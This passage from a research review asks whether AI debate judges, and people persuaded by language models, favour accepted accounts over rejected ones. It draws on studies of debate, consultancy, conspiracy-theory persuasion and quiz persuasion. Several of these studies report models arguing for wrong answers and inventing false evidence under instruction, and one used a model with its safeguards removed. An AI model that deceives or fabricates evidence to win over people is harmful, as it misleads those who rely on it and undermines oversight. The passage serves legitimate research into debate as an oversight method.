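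They reused their existing debates. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had played the debaters, to answer each question directly, then counted whichever debater had defended that answer as the protagonist. They selected consultancies in the same way. The debaters therefore had the same instructions whether or not they believed their answer.

In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge rejected the protagonist's wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more of its right ones. An opponent therefore gives the judge some protection when a model argues for a wrong answer it holds.

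The judge was still less accurate when the protagonist was wrong than when it was right. This would happen if models argued better for positions they believe, because a wrong protagonist's advantage from belief would counter its opponent's advantage from arguing for the truth. But questions that mislead a strong model are likely to mislead a weaker judge too, so accuracy could fall even if the protagonist argued no better than its opponent.

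The nine tasks also differ in where the model's belief came from. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, so their belief usually came from the article. In five others, the closed tasks, the debaters and the judge had the same information, and a debater's belief depended on its training and reasoning. The closed tasks are more like a contested factual question.

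On the closed tasks, Kenton and colleagues also found that the correct answer was especially easy to argue for. The debaters' overall ratings differed less there than on the tasks with an article, so the verdict seems to have depended less on which debater was arguing and more on which answer it had. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges rely on debaters more when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. On closed tasks, a judge can use what it already knows. The frequent wins for correct answers, like the consistency of Carro and colleagues' judge, could therefore come from the judge's knowledge as well as from better arguments.

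A model's choice of side is also an imperfect sign of what it believes. When Carro and colleagues told models that the judge held the opposite view, the models often chose to defend the judge's side instead of their own, but they rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for an answer without mentioning a judge.

### Writing against a default view

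Win rates depend on the judge, but researchers can also look directly at what models write when asked to take a side. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. Each issue had a neutral version, such as "capitalism", and two slanted versions, "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". They tested eight models from late 2024 on 636,000 prompts, made from 1,000 of the templates, with five responses to each prompt. Another model then classified every response on a five-point scale from entirely positive to entirely negative.

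With neutral wording, each model took one position in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues. Its usual position was neutral on 69 of these and leaned one way on the other 111.

The models could usually write for either side. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly positive texts on 167 issues when asked for them, and mostly negative texts on 197 when asked for those. But it often included unrequested points for the other side. This hedging was its most common response on 77 of the positively worded issues and 86 of the negatively worded ones.

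The model was also less likely to write against a view it held strongly. Röttger and colleagues found that the more often GPT-4o-mini was entirely positive about an issue under neutral wording, the less often it was entirely negative when the prompt asked for criticism. The correlation across issues was −0.65, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Likewise, the more often it was entirely negative under neutral wording, the less often it was entirely positive when asked for praise.

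Some of this correlation comes from uncontested issues. Of the 212 issues, 25 are about crime, such as domestic violence, or hateful ideology. GPT-4o-mini is almost never positive about these by default and readily condemns them, which strengthens the correlation but isn't evidence about political disputes. Leaving them out would show how much of the correlation remains.

Hedging would weaken a dissenting debater, but debaters usually get stricter instructions than users give when they ask for a blog post. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that winning was the main objective and that they must not concede. Under similar instructions, the models in *Advising or Convincing?* argued either side of a contested question at full strength. The reluctance that Röttger and colleagues measured may therefore be weaker in debates, or disappear. Their study also measured only the position a text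 took, so a hedged text in their data might still be persuasive.

The models had very similar default positions. Röttger and colleagues compared models using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. Averaged over the issues, the largest difference between any two models was 0.02. The clearest exceptions were two issues about Chinese politics, on which Qwen, developed in China, was less critical than the other models. If a debate's judge and debaters are as alike as these models, the judge will often start out agreeing with the debater that is defending its own default position.

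Shared training text could explain these similarities, but Röttger and colleagues could not identify the cause. Developers also train models towards general aims such as truthfulness, fairness and kindness, which may push them towards one side of a political issue without anyone intending it.

### Do models have fewer arguments for the dissenting side?

A debater willing to argue either side may still have few arguments to offer. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 essays by human contributors to 195 *New York Times* debates with essays on the same questions by five current models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used a language model to extract each essay's main argument and judge how far each pair of arguments overlapped. They counted an argument as unique if it did not substantially overlap with any other in its group.

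Larger groups have more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculated the share of arguments that would be unique if every group were the same size. If a group has n arguments, and argument i overlaps with d_i of the others, the chance that it has no match in a random sample of m arguments is

C(n − 1 − d_i, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this over the group gives the unique rate. With one representative argument from each model, it was 3.4% for the models and 65.3% for the human writers.

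Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the neurotic pursuit of sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. Other human writers wrote about religious purification, the history of soap advertising or how standards of hygiene differ between cultures.

The models also gave similar supporting points. In 16 debates where people and models had reached the same main argument, 9.1% of the models' supporting points were unique, compared with 41.0% of the human ones. People more often cited a particular case or a concrete measure, while the models more often cited general principles and unnamed research. The pattern also held in six recent *Boston Review* forums. Most were too new to have been in the training text of the models with known cutoff dates, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

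When Kim and colleagues told each model to write essays that differed as much as possible from one another, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. Each model still covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made.

This narrowing seems to affect both sides of a question about equally. For 26 debates with a clear yes or no side, Kim and colleagues measured how many supporting points two essays on the same side had in common. The model essays came from the prompts that asked for variety:

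| Writers | Essays in favour | Essays against |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40.5% | 35.0% |
| Models | 66.3% | 60.0% |

The models repeated points more than people did, by about 26 percentage points when arguing for a proposal and 25 when arguing against one. But the side against a proposal may hold the majority view. Nobody has yet sorted these debates by which side dominates the training text, so the similar increases do not rule out a disadvantage for the dissenting side.

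Other results from the same experiments suggest how such a disadvantage might arise. Together, the five models reproduced 98.1% of the main arguments that several human writers had made, but 67.8% of those that only one had made. Models are therefore more likely to miss the best case for a dissenting position that depends on one unusual argument than for a position whose arguments are widely known. This would not apply to every dissenting view, because some unpopular positions also have widely known arguments.

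A judge may also prefer familiar arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models, which score text during training based on what people tend to prefer. All six favoured essays whose main argument another writer had also made over essays with a unique one. For human essays, the evaluators preferred the common argument on 59% to 75% of debate topics, and all but the lowest figure were statistically significant. These evaluators did not judge debates, and a common argument may be common because it is good. But if debate judges have the same preference, a dissenting debater that finds an unusual argument may get less credit for it.

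## Are models better at persuading people of accepted accounts than of rejected ones?

An AI judge may already share the debaters' opinions, which makes it hard to tell whether one side argued better. Experiments on persuading people partly avoid this problem because researchers can recruit people who have not made up their minds. They can then have the same model argue for or against a claim and measure how far each person's belief moves. As in consultancy, the model has no opponent. If models argue better for the majority view in their training text, they should move people further towards accepted accounts than towards rejected ones.

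### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, made this comparison in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. They then had a text conversation with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again.

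The theories included a faked moon landing, a hidden plot to kill President Kennedy and a laboratory origin for COVID-19. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' claims false and 2% true. The model arguing against a theory was therefore nearly always arguing for a position that was true as well as accepted.

The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first used a version retrained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard model. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. In the third, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

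| Model | Fall in belief when arguing against the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 points | 13.6 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 11.0 points | 4.6 points |

When the model could invent evidence, the difference between persuading people of accepted accounts and of rejected ones was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals include an advantage for the accepted account of at most about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second. The experiments had no control group, so a general drift in the ratings could have made one side look more persuasive and the other less. However, earlier studies of this kind found almost no change in people who talked to a model about something else.

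Large shifts were more common when the model argued against a participant's theory, a difference the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of participants in that condition moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the model argued for the theory. The fourth experiment had the same pattern. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. The scale could also explain some of the difference, because the average starting belief was 55, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40. In any case, a debate judge who starts near the middle needs only a small shift to change the verdict.

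Participants' ratings do not clearly show which side argued better. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger and said they contained more new information. Novelty may help a dissenting side, since people have often heard the standard objections to a famous theory. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the model argued as instructed, the model arguing against the theory got slightly better ratings overall.

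### Unwilling or unable?

The accuracy instruction cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because the model failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect on belief was only 64% of what it had been without the instruction.

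These figures allow a rough estimate of how much each change mattered. Suppose the model had argued as well as before whenever it complied. The average rise in belief would have been

0.852 × 11.9 − 0.148 × 14.4 = 8.0

Non-compliance alone would therefore have cut the rise from 11.9 points to about 8.0, and that cut is slightly more than half of the total drop. Weaker arguments would account for the rest. This assumes that the theories the model did not promote were otherwise typical, but they may have had the fewest true facts to support them.

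Costello and colleagues made a more careful comparison by limiting both groups to conversations in which the model would have promoted the theory if asked. Arguing against the theory was 3.1 points more effective than arguing for it, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. They treat this experiment as exploratory because they did not preregister a separate plan for it.

A difference in skill therefore seems to appear when the model cannot invent evidence. This could be a truth advantage, since a false theory has fewer true facts in its favour, or it could arise because the training text contains fewer arguments for the theory. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because invented evidence would make up for either shortage.

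The model could sometimes persuade people without inventing much. Without the accuracy instruction, the fact-check rated 22.8% of the standard model's supporting claims false when it promoted a theory, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. But in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 11.5 points. The model could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them harmless, but an opponent in a debate could supply that context.

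The fourth experiment tested four of the leading models of the time with their usual safeguards, and again allowed them to invent evidence. Three of them usually complied:

| Model | Share of conversations promoting the theory as told | Rise in belief when told to promote it | Fall in belief when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |
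| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |

Averaged over the three models, belief rose by 20.1 points when the models promoted the theories and fell by 20.3 when they argued against them. Claude did better at promoting the theories and Gemini at arguing against them, with Grok in between. If the balance of the training text were the main influence, the three models would probably lean the same way, because large collections of web text tend to be similar. Differences in how developers trained the models to behave seem a more likely explanation, and Gemini's lower compliance explains some of its weaker result at promotion.

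OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by contrast, complied in only 21.4% of conversations when told to promote a conspiracy theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5%, and belief fell by 14.0 points as a result. This shows that GPT-5.2 usually refused to argue for conspiracy theories, but not that it would have argued for them badly. A model like this would lose most debates when assigned the dissenting side, and its win rate alone would not show whether it lacked arguments or declined to use them.

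### Arguing about events after the training data ends

Facts seem to be the main reason these conversations persuade people. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had models talk to people who believed a conspiracy theory, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. It made little difference to how much belief fell when they halved the length of the model's responses, revealed that the model wanted to persuade, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

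The amount of information also seems to matter in political persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems moved people's views on policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 51 words, sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. But more claims do not always help. Practising against the AI led the debaters to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

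Two versions of Google's Gemini reduced belief in conspiracy theories about events that happened after the models were trained. This should have been difficult if persuasion depends on facts that a model learned in training. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment run within 11 days of the July 2024 shooting that wounded Donald Trump, and another run about a week after a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, in September 2025. The models talked to people who held, or seemed to hold, a conspiracy theory about the event. Belief fell by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 points in the Kirk experiment, compared with control groups that talked to the model about something unrelated.

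The researchers gave the models a summary of news reports in the prompt, and in the Kirk experiment they also allowed web searches. Even so, the model wrongly denied in 34 conversations that Kirk had been murdered. Facts alone had little effect. Another group read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and their belief fell by only about 1 point more than that of people who had the unrelated conversation.

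The model also changed its tactics when less information was available. Almost nothing was public about the motives of the man who shot Trump. In conversations about that shooting, the share of the model's sentences that used evidence and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older theories. The model more often urged caution while so little was known, asked the participant questions, or recommended credible sources. More information was available about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations the model's tactics were closer to those it used for older theories.

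A model can therefore argue effectively for an accepted account without training on any text about the event, at least when someone supplies the basic facts. Its training text may still help more generally, because many discussions of older conspiracy theories include reasons to doubt cover-ups and advice to wait for evidence, which apply equally well to new theories.

The fall of about 7 points is smaller than the 11 to 13 points GPT-4o achieved with older theories, which might suggest that a lack of training text weakened the arguments. But the experiments used different models and different participants. Most participants in the shooting studies already leaned towards a theory, while those who talked to GPT-4o were undecided. New beliefs may also be easier to change because people have had less time to get attached to them, which would hide some of the effect of the model having fewer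 facts.

Standardised effects make the difference look larger than it is. *Just the Facts* reports effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations for the 2024 experiments that introduced these conversations, and 0.38 and 0.37 after the two shootings. But the size of a standard deviation depends on how much participants' initial ratings vary. GPT-4o's 12.1-point reduction was 1.06 standard deviations because everyone in that experiment started with a rating between 25 and 75. With the wider spread of ratings in the Trump experiment, the same reduction would have been about 0.66 standard deviations.

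If the training text gives the accepted account its advantage, that advantage should be smaller for events the text does not cover. Testing this requires having models argue both for and against conspiracy theories about such recent events and comparing the results. Nobody has done this yet, and in the experiments after the shootings, models argued only against the theories.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

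In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders chatted with people taking a ten-question quiz. The researchers randomly assigned persuaders to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for successful persuasion. Quiz takers accepted Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

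This apparent truth advantage is misleading because people who took the quiz alone were already right 70.2% of the time. Compared with them, people who talked to Claude were 12.2 percentage points more accurate when it argued for the right answer and 15.1 points less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

These changes are also hard to compare, because accuracy of 70.2% leaves less room to improve than to get worse. The Elo scale allows for this by using the odds of each answer. If p is the share choosing the persuader's answer after the conversation and q is the share choosing it without one, the effect of the arguments in Elo points is

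400 × log₁₀[(p / (1 − p)) / (q / (1 − q))]

For right answers, p is 0.824 and q is 0.702, which gives 119 points. For wrong answers, p is 0.449 and q is 0.298, which gives 113. For human persuaders, the same calculation gives 71 points for right answers and 61 for wrong ones. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 had an effect of 89 points for right answers and 139 for wrong ones. These figures are rough because they combine people and questions with different starting points, and because the accuracy Liu and colleagues report for right answers is lower than the acceptance rate. But there is no sign in them that the models argued much better for right answers.

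People's acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each additional question, while their acceptance of its right answers did not reliably change. A judge who reads many arguments from one model may learn to distrust it in the same way.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that the persuasive advantage of being right depends on how confident the listener is. They used questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge that people often get wrong. Across 677 pooled conversations in which a model argued against a person's first answer, the model persuaded the person 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident and 17 points for people who had been 90% confident.

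Most of this advantage came from people who were confident and right, because they were harder to talk out of their answer. Conversation seemed to matter too. When the model stated an answer without giving reasons, even confident people were no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. They may have needed to hear an argument before they could use their knowledge to find its flaws. The conspiracy experiments with GPT-4o excluded people with confident opinions, so we would expect little truth advantage there based on these results.

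Models conceded in 8.0% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a right one. Nearly half of the concessions came from one puzzle, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where the wrong answer was hard to defend without contradiction. When Jones and colleagues excluded conversations with a concession, the overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, but the effect of confidence remained.

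### Do persuaders do better when they believe their side?

In these quizzes, the right answer was also the one the model would have given if asked directly. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their models might be more persuasive when they argue for answers they already favour. People often got the questions wrong, so human persuaders could believe a wrong answer.

In their fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned answers for people and OpenAI's GPT-5 to argue for. In the final conversation with each listener, GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when its assigned answer was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference just short of statistical significance. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when their answer was right and 33% when it was wrong, a significant difference.

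The human persuaders had all answered the same questions themselves beforehand. They succeeded 50% of the time when they argued for their own first answer and 48% when they argued against it, so belief made almost no difference on average. It did seem to matter once Jones and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Assigned answer | Persuader had first chosen it | Persuader had first chosen the other answer |
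|---|---|---|
| Right | 56% | 74% |
| Wrong | 43% | 26% |

Persuaders who had believed an answer did better with it when it was wrong, but worse when it was right. If belief generally made people more persuasive, it should have helped in both cases. Jones and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to argue for something they believe is false. That explains the 26%, but not why persuaders did best with right answers they had first rejected.

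The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the pattern. The listener in these conversations always started with the answer the persuader had to argue against, so when persuaders had to defend a wrong answer they had not believed, both people had started with the right one. Those questions were probably easier, which would make the wrong answer harder to defend. The four groups were also small, with 123 conversations in total. Elsewhere, Jones and colleagues report that persuaders defending right answers succeeded 55% of the time when they had first chosen those answers and 57% when they had not. Those rates apparently come from a larger set of conversations, so the 74% may be partly due to chance.

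Models might behave differently from the human persuaders, who often knew little about the subject. Even when they had the right answer, the humans made false statements in 35% of their conversations, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. Still, the human results show that a persuader can argue successfully for a right answer it did not initially believe.

### From one speaker to two

The near-equal results count against a strong version of the hypothesis, that models are clearly more persuasive when defending accepted accounts because their training text gives them much more to say. The accepted accounts in the conspiracy experiments were also nearly always true and probably matched what the models would have said by default, both of which may have helped. Yet when the models could invent evidence, they were on average no more persuasive for accepted accounts than for rejected ones.

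A weaker version of the claim could still be right. Nobody counted how much of the training text supported each theory, and believers write a lot about conspiracy theories, so the accepted account may not always have been the majority view. Participants also chose theories they already found partly credible, so the dissenting side may have had unusually appealing cases. That could have offset a real advantage the models had in arguing for the accepted account.

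The undecided participants also differed from many debate judges. A judge who already accepts the consensus may be hard to persuade otherwise, as the confident people in the quizzes were. Costello and colleagues recruited undecided people, which made the two directions easier to compare but removed one way the consensus side might win a debate.

The type of decision also matters. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said whether they would share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a model argued for it, the proportion rose by less than 9 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, and a judge who must defend a verdict to others might be similarly careful.

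An opponent can also challenge false evidence. At the end of the experiments, the researchers told everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory that they had probably been misled, and a second model corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth, the researchers gave the same kind of correction to people who had heard arguments against their theory, and their belief stayed lower. This suggests that rebuttal hurts the false side more. But the correcting model saw the first model's secret instructions, which a debater normally would not see, and in a debate the other side could reply.

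Finally, a debate can turn a small difference in persuasion into a different verdict. Suppose a judge starts with 53% confidence in a conspiracy theory and hears both sides, and their confidence changes by the sum of the average shifts that standard GPT-4o produced. When both sides can invent evidence, the judge ends at 53 + 11.9 − 12.9, or 52%, and still picks the theory. When both must be accurate, the judge ends at 53 + 4.6 − 11.0, or 46.6%, and picks the accepted account. The shifts may not simply add in real debates. But if many judges start near the midpoint, an asymmetry of a few points, too small for these experiments to detect reliably, could decide a large share of debates.

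## How much of the accuracy measured on contested claims comes from a stronger side?

In debates on contested public claims, both sides speak and the judge often already has an opinion. Two research teams asked their judges for an answer before and after the debate, so we can work out how much accuracy the arguments added. One team also published enough detail to estimate how strongly each side persuaded people when it argued alone.

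### COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 Americans judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. One of the 121 claims was that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those with symptoms. Of the judges, 34 held mainstream views and 34 were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

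GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants. It could quote supplied web sources for either side, and its instructions called winning "the primary objective, not absolute honesty". Each session had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. An answer counts as right here if it matches the dataset's label.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
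| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Judges' final accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, but this gap may overstate the benefit of debate. All 68 judges took part in consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges might have done better in any format. The 6.9-point rise in accuracy during the debates is a fairer measure, because it compares the same judges before and after.

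### How strongly each side persuaded the judges

In the consultancies, each side argued without an opponent. When the consultant argued for the right answer, 74.7% of the judges who had started with the wrong one switched to it. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, 50.7% of those who had started with the right one switched.

| Judges | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
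|---|---|---|
| All | 74.7% | 50.7% |
| Mainstream | 77.5% | 60.5% |
| Sceptical | 72.1% | 39.1% |

The right answer's advantage may not be as large as it looks, because the two columns describe different people. Judges who started with the wrong answer were also more likely to change their minds when the consultant agreed with them, doing so in 18.9% of those sessions, compared with 10.4% for judges who started with the right answer. The judges who started with the wrong answer may have been less sure of it.

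A comparison that includes every session avoids this problem. Consultants for the right answer raised the share of judges choosing it from 61.9% to 83.9% (22.0 points). Consultants for the wrong answer raised the share choosing it from 39.1% to 62.6% (23.5 points). By this measure, the two sides were about equally persuasive.

Because the two sides started from different levels, we can also convert these changes to Elo points, as with the quiz results earlier:

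| Judges | Effect of arguing for the right answer | Effect of arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 203 points | 166 points |
| Mainstream | 225 points | 258 points |
| Sceptical | 184 points | 76 points |

Overall, the right answer had an advantage of 37 points, with a standard error of roughly 50 points. So the advantage could easily be due to chance, and the figures for each group of judges are even less certain.

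Judges with mainstream views were more easily persuaded of the wrong answers than the sceptics were, although we would expect the reverse if mainstream views protected people from false claims. The sceptics may have distrusted any confident adviser on this subject, or the wrong answers may not have conflicted with mainstream views.

### Possible causes of an advantage

If the right answer did have an advantage, better evidence is the obvious explanation. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. By their ratings, consultants for the right answer presented conflicting evidence (facts that contradict the other view) in 52% to 56% of cases, depending on the judges' views. Consultants for the wrong answer did so in 43% to 48% of cases and relied more on appeals to critical thinking.

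The stronger side's evidence could have come from the supplied sources. Rahman and colleagues collected the top 15 Google results for each claim and used GPT-4o to expand the short extracts. They report that factual sources were "abundant and easy to retrieve", while finding misinformation often required targeted searches of unreliable sites or looking through lower-ranked results. Giving both sides something to quote probably reduced the imbalance, but a consultant quoting a journal still had an advantage over one quoting a fringe website.

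The same searches suggest that public text on these claims mostly supported the right answers. GPT-4o was trained on a lot of web text, so its training may also have given it more arguments for those answers. The experiment cannot show how much this mattered, because the model could draw on both its training and the supplied pages in the same argument. GPT-4o may even have added material from its training when it expanded the extracts.

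The judges' own knowledge could also have contributed to the accuracy. A judge who had once read the correct claim in a newspaper might need only a reminder to accept it, whereas a debater defending the wrong answer would have no such memory to draw on.

### Wrong answers that nobody holds

The wrong answer in these debates was not always a dissenting view. Rahman and colleagues took their claims from the dataset in *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023). Its annotators started with news articles that linked to scientific papers, mostly wrote claims based on the articles, and then wrote a false version of each. One true claim was that cloth masks offer much less protection against infection than medical masks. The false version was that cloth masks are just as effective.

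People who doubt that masks work have no particular reason to believe the false version. Someone with mainstream views, who trusts masks in general, may be more likely to believe it. Rahman and colleagues similarly note of their own claims that someone who rightly believes in masks may still misjudge a statement comparing two kinds. This could help explain why mainstream judges were so easily persuaded of wrong answers.

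Other claims did have real supporters. Many people believed that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, was an effective treatment for COVID-19, and a debater defending that claim could draw on articles and testimonials by advocates. By contrast, few people probably had a firm view on another claim, that droplets from talking stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes.

Wang and colleagues took their material from well-regarded news sites, so versions of the true claims had probably appeared many times online. A false version that an annotator made up may have appeared nowhere, which would leave its defender with few ready-made arguments. A real scientific minority usually has its own papers and spokespeople, so the advantage over invented claims could be larger than the advantage over real dissent.

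The labels do not directly measure expert consensus either. An annotator read the abstract of a paper cited in the news article and labelled the claim as supported or refuted. One paper from early in the pandemic may not reflect what most specialists came to think.

### Little-known discoveries

The little-known developments in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues included supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements on each of ten subjects, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The study had 507 human participants in five experiments, and 92 of them judged the same pair of statements before and after reading a debate about it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

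Of these 92 people, 19 changed from the wrong statement to the right one, and four changed the other way. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who began with a false general belief about the subject (for example, that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft), and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with a true one.

The evidence in these debates favoured the true side, and the training text and the model's prior belief almost certainly did too. In one debate, the debater with the false statement had to claim that reliable supersonic flight did not exist in the 1970s, and its opponent replied that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. Yet the true side won only 57.6% of the verdicts across the debates. The debaters had only 100 words per turn, and the judges were not allowed to look anything up.

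The consultancies don't show the same advantage. Accuracy among 80 other participants fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. If consultants argue for the true statement half the time, accuracy close to 50% means people accept true and false statements about equally often. The true side therefore seems to have had an advantage only when judges heard both sides. However, the groups were small, so the difference between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy could be due to chance.

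### The same debates with different judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to several AI models. The debaters were therefore the same in every case, and only the judge changed:

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
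| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Only the rise in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model from Google, were statistically significant. Most models ended close to their starting accuracy, so their final accuracy is poor evidence of which side argued better.

Since the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, the researchers also ran versions in which they prompted the judge to hold a true or false general belief. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. With the false belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Judges had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so some of these differences may come from how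 each model handled conflicting instructions.

In the COVID-19 experiments, accuracy depended partly on the judge's instructions. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time when it judged debates without an assigned character. When Rahman and colleagues gave it the background and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants, but told the debaters nothing about them, it was right 77.3% of the time. That 7.5-point increase is about as large as the whole gain that human judges made from debate.

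In another experiment, Carro and colleagues put several model judges on a panel to discuss the debate before giving a final answer. Each had an assigned true or false belief. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minorities with the true belief gave up the correct answer more often than minorities with the false belief adopted it:

| Panel | True-belief minority gave up the correct answer | False-belief minority adopted the correct answer |
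|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the panels of identical models, the judges with the true belief yielded more often even though they had reported higher confidence. Their training text presumably supported them, so the majority view in that text gave no visible advantage here. But the judges with the false belief may have stuck more closely to their instructions, and the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for confidence. In the mixed panels the pattern was reversed, so correct arguments do not seem to be weaker in general.

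### Stories that only the debaters can read

The best-known early results on debate came from questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read, so no public consensus favoured either side. One question asked whether a family in a story was travelling together to colonise new planets or to make money. The internet is unlikely to contain much text arguing for either answer.

In the 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues, debates raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. These gains are equal to 214 and 276 Elo points. The same calculation for the COVID-19 debates gives 54 points. One side can therefore be much stronger without a majority in the training text. In the Khan debates, the advantage came largely from the story, because the debaters could quote it and software checked that the quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues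 warn that without such checks, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right.

The models' reluctance or inability to defend wrong answers may also have contributed. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges advised by a GPT-4 consultant were right 74% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 87% when it argued for the wrong one, because its false arguments were bad enough to give it away. Human consultants were better at defending wrong answers, deceiving the judge in 40% of those sessions. With GPT-4, judges were no more accurate in debate (78%) than in consultancy (80%).

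The judges in that study also saw the correct answer after every session, so they could learn which kinds of argument to trust. Jones and colleagues found that when people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later accepted advice from a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and from a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they accepted the accurate model's advice 38% of the time and the inaccurate model's 48%. Judges of contested claims may wait years for reliable feedback or never get it.

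### How unequal evidence raises accuracy

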